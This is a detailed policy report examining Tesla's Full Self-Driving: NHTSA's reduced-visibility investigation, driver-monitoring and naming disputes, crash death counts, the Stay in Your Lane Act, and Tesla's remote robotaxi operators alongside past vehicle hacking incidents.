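NHTSA opened that investigation in October 2024, after Tesla reported four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. NHTSA wrote that a Tesla had killed a pedestrian in one of them. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. The upgraded investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to NHTSA (2026), up from 2.4 million.

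By then investigators had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one and another that injured someone. All nine involved FSD Supervised or FSD Beta, the product's earlier name, so a driver was responsible for watching the road each time.

NHTSA is investigating an alleged failure of FSD to recognise when its cameras can't see well enough and to warn the driver in time. Tesla introduced a "degradation detection system" for this purpose when it began moving to cameras alone in 2021. The investigation doesn't directly address whether Tesla should have kept radar. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either missed the poor visibility or gave no alert until "immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or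 never detected it.

Radar is good at detecting a vehicle ahead in fog, so it might have helped in crashes like these. But nobody has published a reconstruction showing what radar on those cars would have detected, or whether the software would have used that information correctly. An earlier warning might also have prevented some of the crashes without any new sensor.

Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began work on an update to the detection system the next day. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it, but probably not the other six.

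On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also said that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. It is meant to give the network the raw light readings from each pixel before ordinary image processing discards detail in very bright and very dark areas. This could help when the sun is in view, but it should help less in thick fog, because water droplets scatter much of the light from a distant car before it reaches the lens. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the technique or which cars had it.

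Nine crashes are few compared with the more than 8 billion miles customers had driven on FSD, but most of those miles were presumably in good visibility, so the fair comparison is with human drivers in similar glare or fog. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting. This weakens the argument from scale too, because a huge collection of driving data is less useful if Tesla can't reliably find the relevant crashes in it.

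### The "Radar Saves Us" document

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, including one about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had already given the agency. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) describes the document as "particularly relevant" to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. It asks for the emails, test records and technical reports behind the document.

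NHTSA has not published the document, and its title alone does not establish that Tesla knew it needed radar. The title could refer to a single test or to an argument that other engineers rejected. The test records would be much more informative. NHTSA also asked how far away Tesla's sensors can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and requested records of any tests in poor visibility that Tesla ran before and after it stopped using radar.

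NHTSA also asked Tesla to explain why, in 2024, it changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the accompanying chime. A quieter warning is harder to justify if the cameras have stopped detecting the car in front. Investigators also asked about the accuracy of Musk's statement that FSD "can operate in all conditions" and of a company post claiming that it could drive in a whiteout.

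Tesla had until 12 August to answer. On 6 August the agency extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about the radar document, photon counting and the individual crashes, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). By early December there had been no recall and the investigation had not been closed, and 试驾备忘录 was still describing it as an ongoing dispute.

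The public may never see much of Tesla's evidence. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla asked the agency to keep an earlier response in the same case entirely confidential, so no public version exists. If Tesla's tests show that its cameras perform well in fog, it has a strong reason to publish the results.

Tesla can fix some camera problems with software. Mexico Business News' *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates* describes how snow or condensation had blocked cameras while people used a feature that drives a parked Tesla slowly to its owner. Tesla improved the detection of blocked cameras, and NHTSA closed that case after finding no major crashes. But a car moving slowly through a car park can stop when its view is blocked, whereas stopping is much more dangerous on a motorway, where fog may also block the view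 of the driver behind.

In November 2026 Tesla released FSD version 15, which adjusts the car's speed in bad weather, according to 试驾备忘录. This is sensible, since slowing down gives the cameras more time to detect an obstacle. So far the only evidence that it works is owners' accounts, including one by a driver in fog, which Musk endorsed.

### Comparisons with cars that use several sensors

Waymo's much better driverless record is some evidence for using several kinds of sensor. But it doesn't show how much the sensors contribute, because Waymo also differs from Tesla in its software, maps and testing, and in the cities where it drives. A badly designed car with lidar could still have a poor record.

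Research benchmarks compare camera-only systems and lidar systems more directly, but they test a narrower ability. One of the best known is nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore released in 2019. In its main detection test, a system gets no credit for finding a car if it places the car more than four metres from its true position. In the years after nuScenes was released, systems that combined lidar with cameras generally located objects more accurately than camera-only systems.

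This suits lidar, which measures position directly. An error of five metres could be disastrous in a queue of traffic but might make no difference to a driver following another car at 100 metres. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that lidar improves measurement, but it doesn't measure how many crashes that improvement would prevent.

### What would show that cameras are enough

Tesla could run a better test by fitting radar and lidar to a few hundred of its own cars and recording the readings without letting those sensors influence the driving. Engineers would then pick out every stretch of driving in glare, fog or dust and count how often the cameras missed a vehicle that another sensor detected, and how often the extra sensors raised a false alarm. Tesla would need to let outsiders check how it chose the stretches, because leaving out the worst ones could determine the result.

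If the cameras detected almost everything in time to brake, Moravy's claim would be well supported, even if lidar measured distances more precisely. If radar regularly detected stopped vehicles two seconds before the cameras did, that would be strong evidence against the claim, because a car at 60 mph travels 176 feet in that time. If adding radar caused dangerous braking more often than it prevented collisions, even after careful engineering, Musk would be right.

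A driverless record in poor visibility would be the most convincing evidence, but it would take much longer to collect. Suppose human drivers had a major collision every 350,000 miles in fog, a figure invented for illustration. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars do better, Tesla would need to drive just over a million miles in fog without a major collision. If fog made up 1 per cent of its driving, that would take about 105 million miles of total driving, more than 50 times what the driverless fleet had covered by the end of September 2026.

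Tesla could avoid much of this burden by claiming less. A camera-only taxi might be safe enough if it did not start trips in fog and pulled over when visibility fell. It would need to recognise poor visibility early, with no driver to warn, and Tesla would have to publish how often its detection system succeeds and fails. Such a taxi might serve Austin well, but it would not meet "all of the self-driving needs", as Moravy told Luján that cameras could.

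## Road limits, driver monitoring and the name Full Self-Driving

A robotaxi's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed to drive in, which can include places, speeds, times of day and weather. For example, a company might design a taxi for one part of Austin, on streets with limits up to 45 mph, by day or night, but not in fog or heavy rain. The taxi would leave its domain if it turned onto a motorway, or if fog rolled in while it waited at a red light. The company therefore needs software that detects changing conditions as well as a boundary on a map.

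### Markey's question about road limits

Markey asked both companies whether they keep their cars inside such domains. Peña said Waymo's was "very well-defined" and covered road types and weather. According to Molla, Moravy said Tesla's FSD Supervised is available on "all public roads", whereas its driverless service in Austin is "geofenced and mapped to a limited area". A geofence is a boundary on a digital map that the software keeps the car inside.

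Markey objected to the first part of that answer. He said Teslas have no technology to stop owners from switching on FSD or Autopilot in unsafe conditions, and partly blamed this for dozens of deaths. He called it "outrageous" and accused Tesla of ignoring the best practices of "every other AV company".

Waymo is a poor comparison for FSD Supervised, though. A Waymo car has nobody at the wheel, so it must stay where its software can drive without help. GM's Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are closer equivalents because they are also Level 2 systems. A one-page summary from Markey's office, quoted in Briefly's *Tesla would have to rein in FSD under new Democratic bill*, says most Level 2 systems work only on pre-mapped roads and names these two as examples. "Most" is doubtful, since many ordinary cars can steer and hold their speed on any road with clear lane markings. But GM and Ford show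 that a company can sell a Level 2 system with built-in road limits.

Tesla's defence is that the driver remains responsible. Tesla states in the small print on its website that FSD needs active supervision, and it has often cited such warnings when sued over serious crashes, according to Reuters. This fits the definition of Level 2, under which the driver must watch the road. If someone turns on cruise control on an icy bend, most people would blame the driver and not the manufacturer. Drivers also set their own limits. Reuters cites research showing that they often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic where it feels unsafe.

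But drivers can only do this well if they know where the software performs badly. Someone who has used FSD on 50 uneventful trips may not realise that the next one, into low sun, is much harder for it. A built-in limit would not depend on the driver's judgement, but it might also switch the system off when a tired driver would do better with it on.

Crash reports could help settle the argument, because NHTSA's form has a field for whether the car was inside the system's approved operating area. Tesla redacts that field on nearly all its reports, along with the crash description and the software version, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their descriptions. By September 2026 Tesla had filed nearly 4,000 reports on driver assistance, about 85 per cent of the industry's total.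 That share probably reflects how much Tesla's customers use these systems, as Lambert acknowledges, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking how many of the crashes happened outside the approved area.

### How Tesla prepared its Robotaxi areas

Moravy wrote that Tesla aimed for its cars to drive in all conditions, but its driverless cars operated within much tighter limits. Nearly a year after the Austin launch, the company had only about 50 Robotaxis there, according to a city presentation that Reuters cited in May 2026. Tesla had also started service in Dallas and Houston that April and published maps of its service areas. A Reuters reporter managed to get three rides in Dallas. Each time, the car left him about 15 minutes' walk from his downtown destination, although the destination was inside the advertised area.

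Moravy's description of the Austin service as "mapped" also seems inconsistent with what Musk told investors in January 2025, when he said Tesla had a "generalized AI solution" that did not need "high-precision maps of a locality". He had earlier dismissed Waymo's local approach as "quite fragile".

Reuters interviewed nine former data labellers, who mark up video to train the software, and a former Tesla engineer. Two people with direct knowledge of the work said Tesla spent months filming the Austin zone before the launch, recording traffic lights, road signs and other features. Labellers then annotated the video so the software could handle difficult situations such as picking up passengers and responding to emergency vehicles. The labelling office in Utah doubled to about 300 people in the six months before the launch and worked mainly on Austin. Tesla had prepared similarly for its Cybercab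 show at a film studio in October 2024, with staff driving prototypes along the route every night for weeks.

These accounts come from unnamed former employees, but they are credible on the main point because Moravy had told the Senate much the same thing three months earlier. They leave it unclear how Tesla used the material. The cars might consult a stored map of traffic lights and lanes as they drive, or Tesla might have trained the network on so many local examples that it handles those streets unusually well. One former employee said Tesla had trained a car for a restricted zone and "you can't get creative outside of that," which suggests the second explanation.

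In either case, a good record in Austin is weaker evidence about safety in a city Tesla has not prepared. But careful preparation is sensible, and Waymo does it on a large scale before opening in a city. The accounts are stronger evidence against Musk's prediction of rapid expansion than against the safety of the cars. In July 2025 he expected Robotaxi to reach half the US population by the end of that year, whereas four of Reuters' sources thought expanding safely could take years.

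### How the car checks that the driver is watching

Tesla has not prepared FSD Supervised in a comparable way for every road its customers use, so it relies on the driver to catch the system's mistakes. According to the Eno Center for Transportation, Moravy told the committee that Tesla's Level 2 system uses eye monitoring and hands-on detection to make sure drivers are alert.

Tesla's first driver-monitoring method was the hands-on check. A sensor measures the turning force that a driver's hands put on the steering wheel, and the car displays a reminder if it detects none. In 2021 the reminder appeared after roughly 30 to 60 seconds, according to *Tesla adds Driver Monitoring System, DMS to Model 3 and Model Y*, an article on the owners' news site Not Tesla App. The check tests attention only indirectly, since a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a message, or watch the road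 closely with a grip too light for the sensor.

In the same year Tesla began using a cabin camera, at first in American cars built without radar. Software uses the image to estimate where the driver is looking and whether their eyes are open. This is a much closer measure of attention, though a driver can stare straight ahead while thinking about something else. Even an alert driver needs time to understand what has gone wrong before steering or braking.

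Koopman (2023) told a House subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* that cars with poor driver monitoring and badly designed controls are prone to cause injury and death. He considered Level 2 (partly automated) driving a convenience and attributed the documented safety gains to other features in the same cars. He therefore wanted Congress to include partly automated systems in any law on automated vehicles.

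In November 2019 Markey told an earlier Commerce Committee hearing that Tesla should disable Autopilot until it stopped drivers from evading its driver-monitoring checks. He cited a report of a driver who fell asleep while a Tesla travelled 14 miles, according to Claims Journal (2019). NHTSA opened an investigation into Autopilot in 2021 after several Teslas hit emergency vehicles. In 2023 Tesla recalled cars to install software that was better at detecting inattention and warning the driver. In May 2026 the agency was still investigating whether that update had been enough, according to Reuters.

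That September, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, asked NHTSA to act after NBC News found dozens of videos that appeared to show Tesla drivers asleep or otherwise disengaged in moving cars. His office's *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026) says the drivers were using Autopilot or FSD. If the videos are genuine, some drivers still get past the checks. The videos can't show how common this is, because people film and share unusual behaviour. Tesla is better placed to answer that question, and could publish how often its cameras detect a driver looking away, for how long, and how many of those drivers ignore the first warning.

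The company has also sent drivers mixed messages. Moravy warned in his written statement that reading or sending a text takes a driver's eyes off the road for five seconds, long enough at 55 mph to cover the length of a football field. Three months earlier, Musk had told shareholders, "We almost feel comfortable allowing people to text and drive", and said Tesla would allow it within a month or two. Tesla had not allowed it by late May 2026. Letting drivers text would remove the supervision that FSD Supervised depends on for safety, unless the software had become good enough to drive alone.

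NHTSA raised a related concern with Tesla about a function that recommended turning on FSD when a driver might not be able to supervise it continuously. The agency feared this would encourage drowsy or impaired people to use the system, contrary to Tesla's manuals. Tesla could answer that a drowsy person who is going to drive anyway may be safer with FSD on. That might be true for the next few minutes, but a driver who learns to rely on the system when tired may also be more willing to set out tired.

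### Luján's charge about sales staff

Luján made the more serious accusation, reported by Molla, that Tesla salespeople were teaching buyers to get around the hands-on check with devices sold on Amazon. He said he had evidence of this. If so, Tesla's staff were undermining the supervision that Tesla cites in its defence.

According to the Eno Center for Transportation, Moravy defended the system by citing the two checks, on the driver's eyes and hands. Luján responded that Tesla must make sure its customers cannot buy devices to override them. In that part of the transcript *Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel*, a questioner, probably Luján, asks whether the witness would "commit to sending an order out" telling people to stop. Neither Molla nor the Eno Center reports that Moravy made such a commitment, and neither describes Luján's evidence.

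Moravy's point about the two checks has some merit, because fooling a steering wheel sensor does not by itself fool a camera pointed at the driver's face. But it doesn't address the allegation about the sales staff. A few employees giving bad advice would call for discipline and training, but the same advice in many showrooms would suggest that managers knew or weren't checking. Tesla could find out how widespread the advice is by sending in mystery shoppers.

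Tesla has less control over what other companies sell. Amazon had removed listings for such devices, according to The Daily Beast's *Amazon Pulls Devices That Tesla Drivers Use to Trick Their Vehicles*, but Luján's complaint implies buyers could still find them there. Better detection in the car would be more dependable than trying to remove every listing.

### The names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

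A driver who believes the car can drive itself has less reason to watch the road. Cantwell told the committee that Tesla knew its technology needed human supervision but was free to sell it as Autopilot because there were "no federal guardrails". She credited California with forcing a change. Markey told Moravy that it was "very misleading" to call a product full self-driving when the driver had to supervise it.

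California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers in the state, began investigating Tesla's advertising in 2021 and filed accusations in November 2023. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and to a sentence on Tesla's website about trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and found that Tesla had broken state law. The DMV adopted those findings on 16 December, according to *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (California DMV, 2025).

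The judge treated the two names differently. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that Autopilot belonged to "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The judge called Full Self-Driving "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual", according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. The distinction makes sense because an aircraft's autopilot also needs a pilot to watch it, so the name could be accurate and still mislead people who don't know that. "Full self-driving" is much harder to defend as an accurate name in a car that needs a driver.

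The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV instead put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name Autopilot or have its dealer licence suspended for 30 days. Cantwell's remark that Tesla had to change its marketing "or lose the ability to sell in that state" was broadly right, although she left out that the ban would have lasted a month.

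Tesla changed the two names at different times.

| Name | What Tesla did | When |
|---|---|---|
| Full Self-Driving Capability | Replaced it with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | After the DMV's accusations of November 2023 |
| Autopilot | Stopped selling it as a separate product in the US and Canada, and dropped the name from its California marketing | January and February 2026 |

On 17 February, thirteen days after the hearing, the California DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had done enough to avoid suspension. The change also suited Tesla commercially. Its new cars now come with only cruise control as standard, and the company steers buyers towards an FSD subscription at $99 a month, according to Carscoops.

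The DMV thus accepted the name Moravy used at the hearing, "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Markey's objection went further than the ruling, since the product he criticised already had that warning in its name. His argument is still reasonable, because "Supervised" contradicts "Full Self-Driving", which makes the name an odd description of the product, and owners usually drop the word in conversation.

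Tesla complied with the ruling but has contested it. In 2023 it argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had waited too long to object. It also argued that the case violated its right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). After the decision, Tesla said that "not one single customer" had come forward with a problem, as quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla dispels reports of 'sales suspension' in California*. On 13 February 2026 it sued to overturn the ruling, arguing that the DMV had never proved that consumers were confused about whether the cars needed a driver.

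The argument about delay is irrelevant to whether the names were misleading. The argument about confusion is better, because many buyers read the warnings, and owners soon learn that the car reminds them to pay attention. But a polling expert Tesla itself hired for the DMV case found that roughly a third of the buyers surveyed were at least partly confused by the names, according to Electrek. Partial confusion could mean anything from being unsure about a feature to believing it is safe to sleep, so the poll doesn't show how many people would drive dangerously as a result.

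A group of California buyers is suing Tesla over its claim that cars sold since October 2016 had the hardware needed for full self-driving. On 16 October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that they could not sue as a class because they could not show that every buyer had seen the claim. The court did not decide whether the claim was true, and the case continues, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Musk had already acknowledged in April that millions of cars built between early 2019 and early 2023 lack the computers and cameras to drive unsupervised, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) reported.

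The company uses plainer names abroad. In China it now sells the product as Tesla Assisted Driving, according to Electrek's *Tesla now calls FSD Tesla Assisted Driving in China* (2026), and in October 2026 Claims Journal reported that Tesla had dropped the "Self-Driving" branding to satisfy European regulators. In April, however, Tesla made a stronger claim to drivers when a software update changed the label on the car's screen from "Autopilot" to "Self-Driving", according to S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite*.

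Nobody has yet shown how much the name affects crashes. Tesla could test this by showing different names to randomly chosen groups of owners and comparing how often the cabin camera records them looking away. Drivers would lose nothing if Tesla used a plainer name in the meantime.

### Deaths linked to Autopilot and FSD

Senators used several death counts to argue that these problems have had fatal results. The figures come from different people and cover different systems.

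| Figure | Who counted | System named | What the senator said about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 13 fatal crashes | NHTSA, in a 2024 report cited by Cantwell | Autopilot | NHTSA "linked" the system to the crashes |
| 65 deaths | Safety advocates, whom Cantwell did not name | "Tesla's automated technologies" | The advocates "linked" the deaths to the technologies |
| "Dozens of deaths" | Markey gave the figure in his exchange with Moravy | Autopilot and FSD | Drivers' freedom to use the systems on any road was part of the cause |
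| Jeffrey Nissen, killed in April 2024 | Cantwell described the case | Autopilot | The system did not detect his stopped motorcycle |

The 65 deaths may include those in NHTSA's 13 crashes, so the numbers can't be added. None of the figures is a rate, so they don't show whether people using Autopilot die more or less often per mile than other drivers. Markey's "dozens" is consistent with the advocates' count, but it is consistent with NHTSA's figure alone only if the 13 crashes killed several people each.

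"Linked" is also weaker than "caused". NHTSA's crash-reporting order covers serious crashes in which a system was on within 30 seconds of impact, whoever was at fault, so it can include a crash in which another driver hit a Tesla at a junction. Establishing the cause requires knowing what the software detected, when it braked, where the driver was looking and whether an attentive person could have stopped in time. In many crashes both the software and the driver will have failed, because either could have prevented the impact.

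Describing Nissen's death in her opening statement, Cantwell said as a fact that Autopilot "failed to recognize his stopped motorcycle". Later, when questioning witnesses, she more carefully attributed this claim to his family. Her account does not establish whether the software, the driver or both caused the crash. She also raised the family's argument in a Florida case that Tesla was negligent because of how it had marketed Autopilot, even though a driver was supposed to be watching.

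Lambert has tried to find more of the fatal crashes by matching Tesla's redacted reports to local news. The reports still give the city, month, vehicle and crash time, in Coordinated Universal Time. He converts the crash time to local time, compares it with the time the police gave, and checks that the vehicle and the fatal outcome agree. A good match can show that a driver assistance system was involved in a crash that newspapers had treated as ordinary, but not why the crash happened. The missing software version also makes it harder to tell Autopilot from FSD.

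The 13 crashes are therefore good reason to investigate Tesla's systems, and NHTSA has done so repeatedly. But they are incomplete evidence for Markey's claim about road limits, because they don't show how many of the people killed would have lived if the system had been unavailable on that road or in those conditions.

### The Stay in Your Lane Act

Markey's remedy was the U.S. Senate's *Stay in Your Lane Act* (2025), a bill he and Blumenthal introduced on 17 December 2025, the day after the DMV's decision. It would apply to any system that can steer and control speed together for a sustained period. That includes FSD Supervised and similar Level 2 systems but not plain cruise control.

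Each manufacturer would have to define the conditions in which its system is designed to work safely, send that definition to NHTSA and publish the same text on its website. It would also have to ensure that the system does not operate outside those conditions, or face civil penalties. The rules would take effect 180 days after the bill became law.

The manufacturer writes its own definition of the domain, and the bill does not require NHTSA to approve it. Tesla could therefore declare that FSD Supervised is designed for all public roads, as Moravy told Markey. But the bill defines "safely" as presenting "no more than an inconsequential risk", and a domain includes weather as well as roads. If Tesla included fog, for example, it would be publicly vouching for its cameras in conditions that NHTSA is already investigating. If it excluded fog, its cars would have to recognise fog reliably and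 block the use of FSD in it.

Much would depend on whether the driver counts as part of the system. Tesla could argue that FSD Supervised presents little risk on any road when an attentive person is watching. The bill's wording favours Markey because it defines the system as hardware and software, without mentioning a driver. But a strict reading could be too demanding. Level 2 software often makes mistakes that a driver has to correct, so GM and Ford might also struggle to show that their software alone presents only an inconsequential risk, even on mapped motorways. Congress could avoid this by setting separate tests for supervised and driverless systems.

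Road limits also wouldn't prevent failures in everyday driving. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas after connecting FSD to 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Electrek. The agency is investigating cars that ran red lights or drove into opposing lanes. A limit would prevent these failures only if it kept FSD off roads with traffic lights and oncoming cars, which would exclude most city driving. A badly designed limit could also add a risk if the software handed control back to an unprepared driver just as the car entered fog at 60 mph. Tesla would need to warn the driver and slow the car before handing over control.

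The bill was in committee at the time of the hearing, according to Medill on the Hill, a news service run by Northwestern University's journalism school. The *Stay in Your Lane Act* page on PolicySoup, a legislative tracker, still listed it as in committee in June 2026. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and Markey would have to reintroduce it.

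## Remote human control and the hacking question

A Robotaxi without a safety monitor has nobody on board to correct its mistakes, but Tesla employees in offices in Texas and California can help it remotely and, in some situations, drive it. A connection that lets an employee move a car from another city might also let an intruder do so. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat who worked on national security before entering Congress, asked Tesla and Waymo about intruders. Neither he nor Moravy mentioned the remote employees in that exchange.

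### Moravy's answers to Kim

Kim asked whether any cyberattack had ever reached a Tesla's data or features, or gained control of the car. *Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel* records Moravy's reply that the controls for "go, stop, steer" were in "a core embedded central layer that cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle". He said two people, each with their own key, must approve any firmware (the software built into the car's computers) before a car will accept it. As for whether anyone had ever taken control of a Tesla, he said "the answer is quite simply no".

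Separating the driving controls from everything else is good design. The touchscreen and the internet connection are the easiest parts of a car to attack, so engineers connect them to the brakes only through a barrier that blocks all but certain messages. But the barrier is also software and can have flaws, so "cannot" is too strong a claim for any connected car.

The two-key rule protects software updates. Before installing an update, the car checks a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and any change to the software makes the signature invalid. If the car requires two signatures, neither a thief with one key nor one dishonest employee can install malicious software. But the rule doesn't cover commands the car already accepts, such as an instruction from the owner's phone to unlock the doors, which an intruder could send without installing anything.

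Moravy's flat "no" was wrong. In 2016 researchers at Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, applied the brakes of a moving Model S from miles away. Tesla fixed the flaws within about ten days and said the risk to customers had been very low. A year later the security researcher Jason Hughes gained control of Tesla's entire fleet, according to Electrek, which challenged Moravy's answer after the hearing. Hughes could send any car the commands that Tesla's own servers could send, which is far less control than steering it at speed. He demonstrated this by moving a parked car on the other side of the country, and Tesla paid him for reporting the problem.

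These were researchers who told Tesla what they had found, and no criminal is publicly known to have taken over a moving Tesla. The incidents are also about a decade old, so they are weak evidence of how secure the cars were in 2026. Moravy could have answered Kim well by saying this.

He also answered only the part of Kim's question about control, not the part about features. In 2022 a German teenager, David Colombo, reported that he could unlock the doors of more than 25 Teslas through a flaw in third-party software that some owners had installed.

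Moravy added that Tesla pays people at hacking events to try to break into its cars, and that it is the only manufacturer to do so. Paying for attacks is good practice because it gives people who find flaws a reason to report them. Unless he meant only contests, his claim that no other manufacturer does this is doubtful, since Fiat Chrysler began paying outsiders for reports of security flaws in 2016.

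### Tesla's letter to Markey

Karen Steakley, Tesla's director of public policy and business development, replied on 26 March to Markey's questions about remote workers. Markey's office published her letter in one file with replies from the other six companies. The file opens with *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026).

Steakley wrote that Tesla's remote assistance operators work in Austin and Palo Alto and step in only when the software or a rider requests help. They can send the car guidance, change its path or destination, restart its systems, and move it a short distance forwards or backwards. In rare cases, when everything else has failed, they can also take "direct vehicle control".

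Operators can take over only at 2 mph or less, and if the car's software grants them access, they can drive at up to 10 mph. Engadget's *Tesla's robotaxis are reportedly remotely driven by humans, sometimes* presents the lower figure as the car's speed at takeover. Elsewhere in the letter, though, Steakley said operators must start direct control from a standstill. The two rules may apply to different functions, but she didn't explain how they relate.

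Her reason for allowing remote driving was that Tesla can quickly move a car out of a bad position without waiting for an employee or the emergency services to reach it. This is a real benefit, as Smith had told the committee that first responders sometimes have to move stuck driverless cars themselves. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that in July 2026 Morrison, the head of NHTSA, gave the industry until the end of the month to stop its cars obstructing emergency crews. The Cybercab makes the problem harder because it has no steering wheel, so a police officer can't get in and drive it away.

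### Whether the two statements fit together

If a worker in Palo Alto can drive a car in Austin, that seems to contradict Moravy's statement that its controls "cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle". His best defence is that Kim had asked about hackers, and the statement could be true of them even if Tesla's own staff can control the car. Moravy had also begun his answer by recalling Musk's fear that someone might take over a car to do something "nefarious", so he was plainly thinking of unauthorised access.

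The statements may also be technically consistent. An operator's commands could go first to the car's driving software, which would check them and pass them to the core layer, so nothing outside the car would touch that layer directly. Steakley's description supports this reading, since she wrote that the software must grant access and that the car checks the connection quality and its own condition before accepting a command. The result is the same for a pedestrian in front of the car, though, because someone in an office is deciding when it moves and where it turns.

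This arrangement also changes the answer to Kim's question, because an intruder who could impersonate an operator would not need to break into the core layer. Tesla has made that difficult. Operators must log in with a hardware device as well as other credentials, Tesla encrypts the connection, and its system assigns cars to operators, who can't choose their own. An intruder who got past all this could drive a stopped Robotaxi at up to 10 mph, which is enough to injure someone but much less dangerous than control at motorway speed.

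That reassurance depends on where Tesla enforces the limit. If the car itself caps its speed at 10 mph, the limit holds even when the operator is an impostor. If only the operator's console applies the limit, an intruder might be able to remove it. Steakley called the limit "enforced" without saying where.

Senators could not have worked this out from Moravy's answer. Moments earlier, Peña had told Kim that nobody could "hack into it, connect to it and drive it remotely", and Moravy introduced his own description as "similar to what Dr. Peña said", so listeners would have concluded that nobody could drive a Tesla remotely either. Futurism's *Splitting Hairs* reported that Moravy told lawmakers Tesla relies on remote operators much as Waymo does, but its supporting quote comes from his answer to Kim, in which he didn't mention operators.

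By the time of the hearing, Tesla employees had crashed two Robotaxis while driving them remotely, the second only weeks earlier, but Tesla was still redacting its crash descriptions. The public had some warning, because Waymo's reply to Markey linked to a June 2025 Reuters article about how Tesla was expected to control its robotaxis remotely. Moravy may simply have answered the question he was asked, but one more sentence explaining that Tesla's own staff could drive the cars slowly in an emergency would have prevented the misunderstanding.

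### Advising a car and driving it

SAE International distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. In remote assistance, a person gives the car information or a suggestion, but its software still does the driving. For example, a car whose lane is blocked by cones might stop and send a worker a request to pass them on the left. If the worker approves after looking at the camera images, the car plans its own path, and it can wait or reject the suggestion if something has changed. Waymo gave Markey an example in which its car delayed following a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross that route.

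In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates while watching video from the car. The car may still impose limits, such as Tesla's 10 mph speed cap, but the person has to notice hazards such as cyclists.

Motorhead points out that remote driving doesn't in itself disqualify a car from Level 4. A Robotaxi that halts in a dead end and waits has reached a safe stop without human help, as Level 4 requires. But it hasn't finished the trip by itself, so the more often this happens, the weaker Tesla's claim that its software can replace a driver.

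### Why delay matters more for driving

Latency is the time a message takes to travel between the car and the remote worker. Both the video sent to a remote driver and the command sent back arrive late. At speed *v*, with a video delay of *t*₁ and a command delay of *t*₂, the car travels an extra distance of *v*(*t*₁ + *t*₂) before it reacts. It also travels while the person is thinking, as it would with a driver inside.

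With a delay of 150 milliseconds each way, the car travels about an extra 11 inches at 2 mph, 4.4 feet at 10 mph and 13 feet at 30 mph. Tesla's speed limit is therefore sensible. Delay also makes steering harder, because the operator reacts to where the car was a moment ago and may overcorrect.

A worker who only gives advice can take several seconds to respond, since the car is either waiting or still driving itself. Accuracy matters more than speed, though a wrong answer can be dangerous. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Markey's office cited this case in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, its report on the seven companies, to challenge their assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

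### What the seven companies disclosed

The companies differed most on remote driving and latency. The delays in the table are for messages travelling one way.

| Company | Can a remote worker drive the vehicle? | Delay disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | None |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Motional | No | 300 milliseconds from the vehicle, 80 back to it |
| Nuro | No | 200 milliseconds |
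| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | None |
| Waymo | No, but see below | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | No | 333 milliseconds at worst |

Tesla was the only company that allowed remote driving, though Waymo has built something close to it. If a Waymo car stops in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained worker can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles. Waymo said in February that it had never used this tool outside training.

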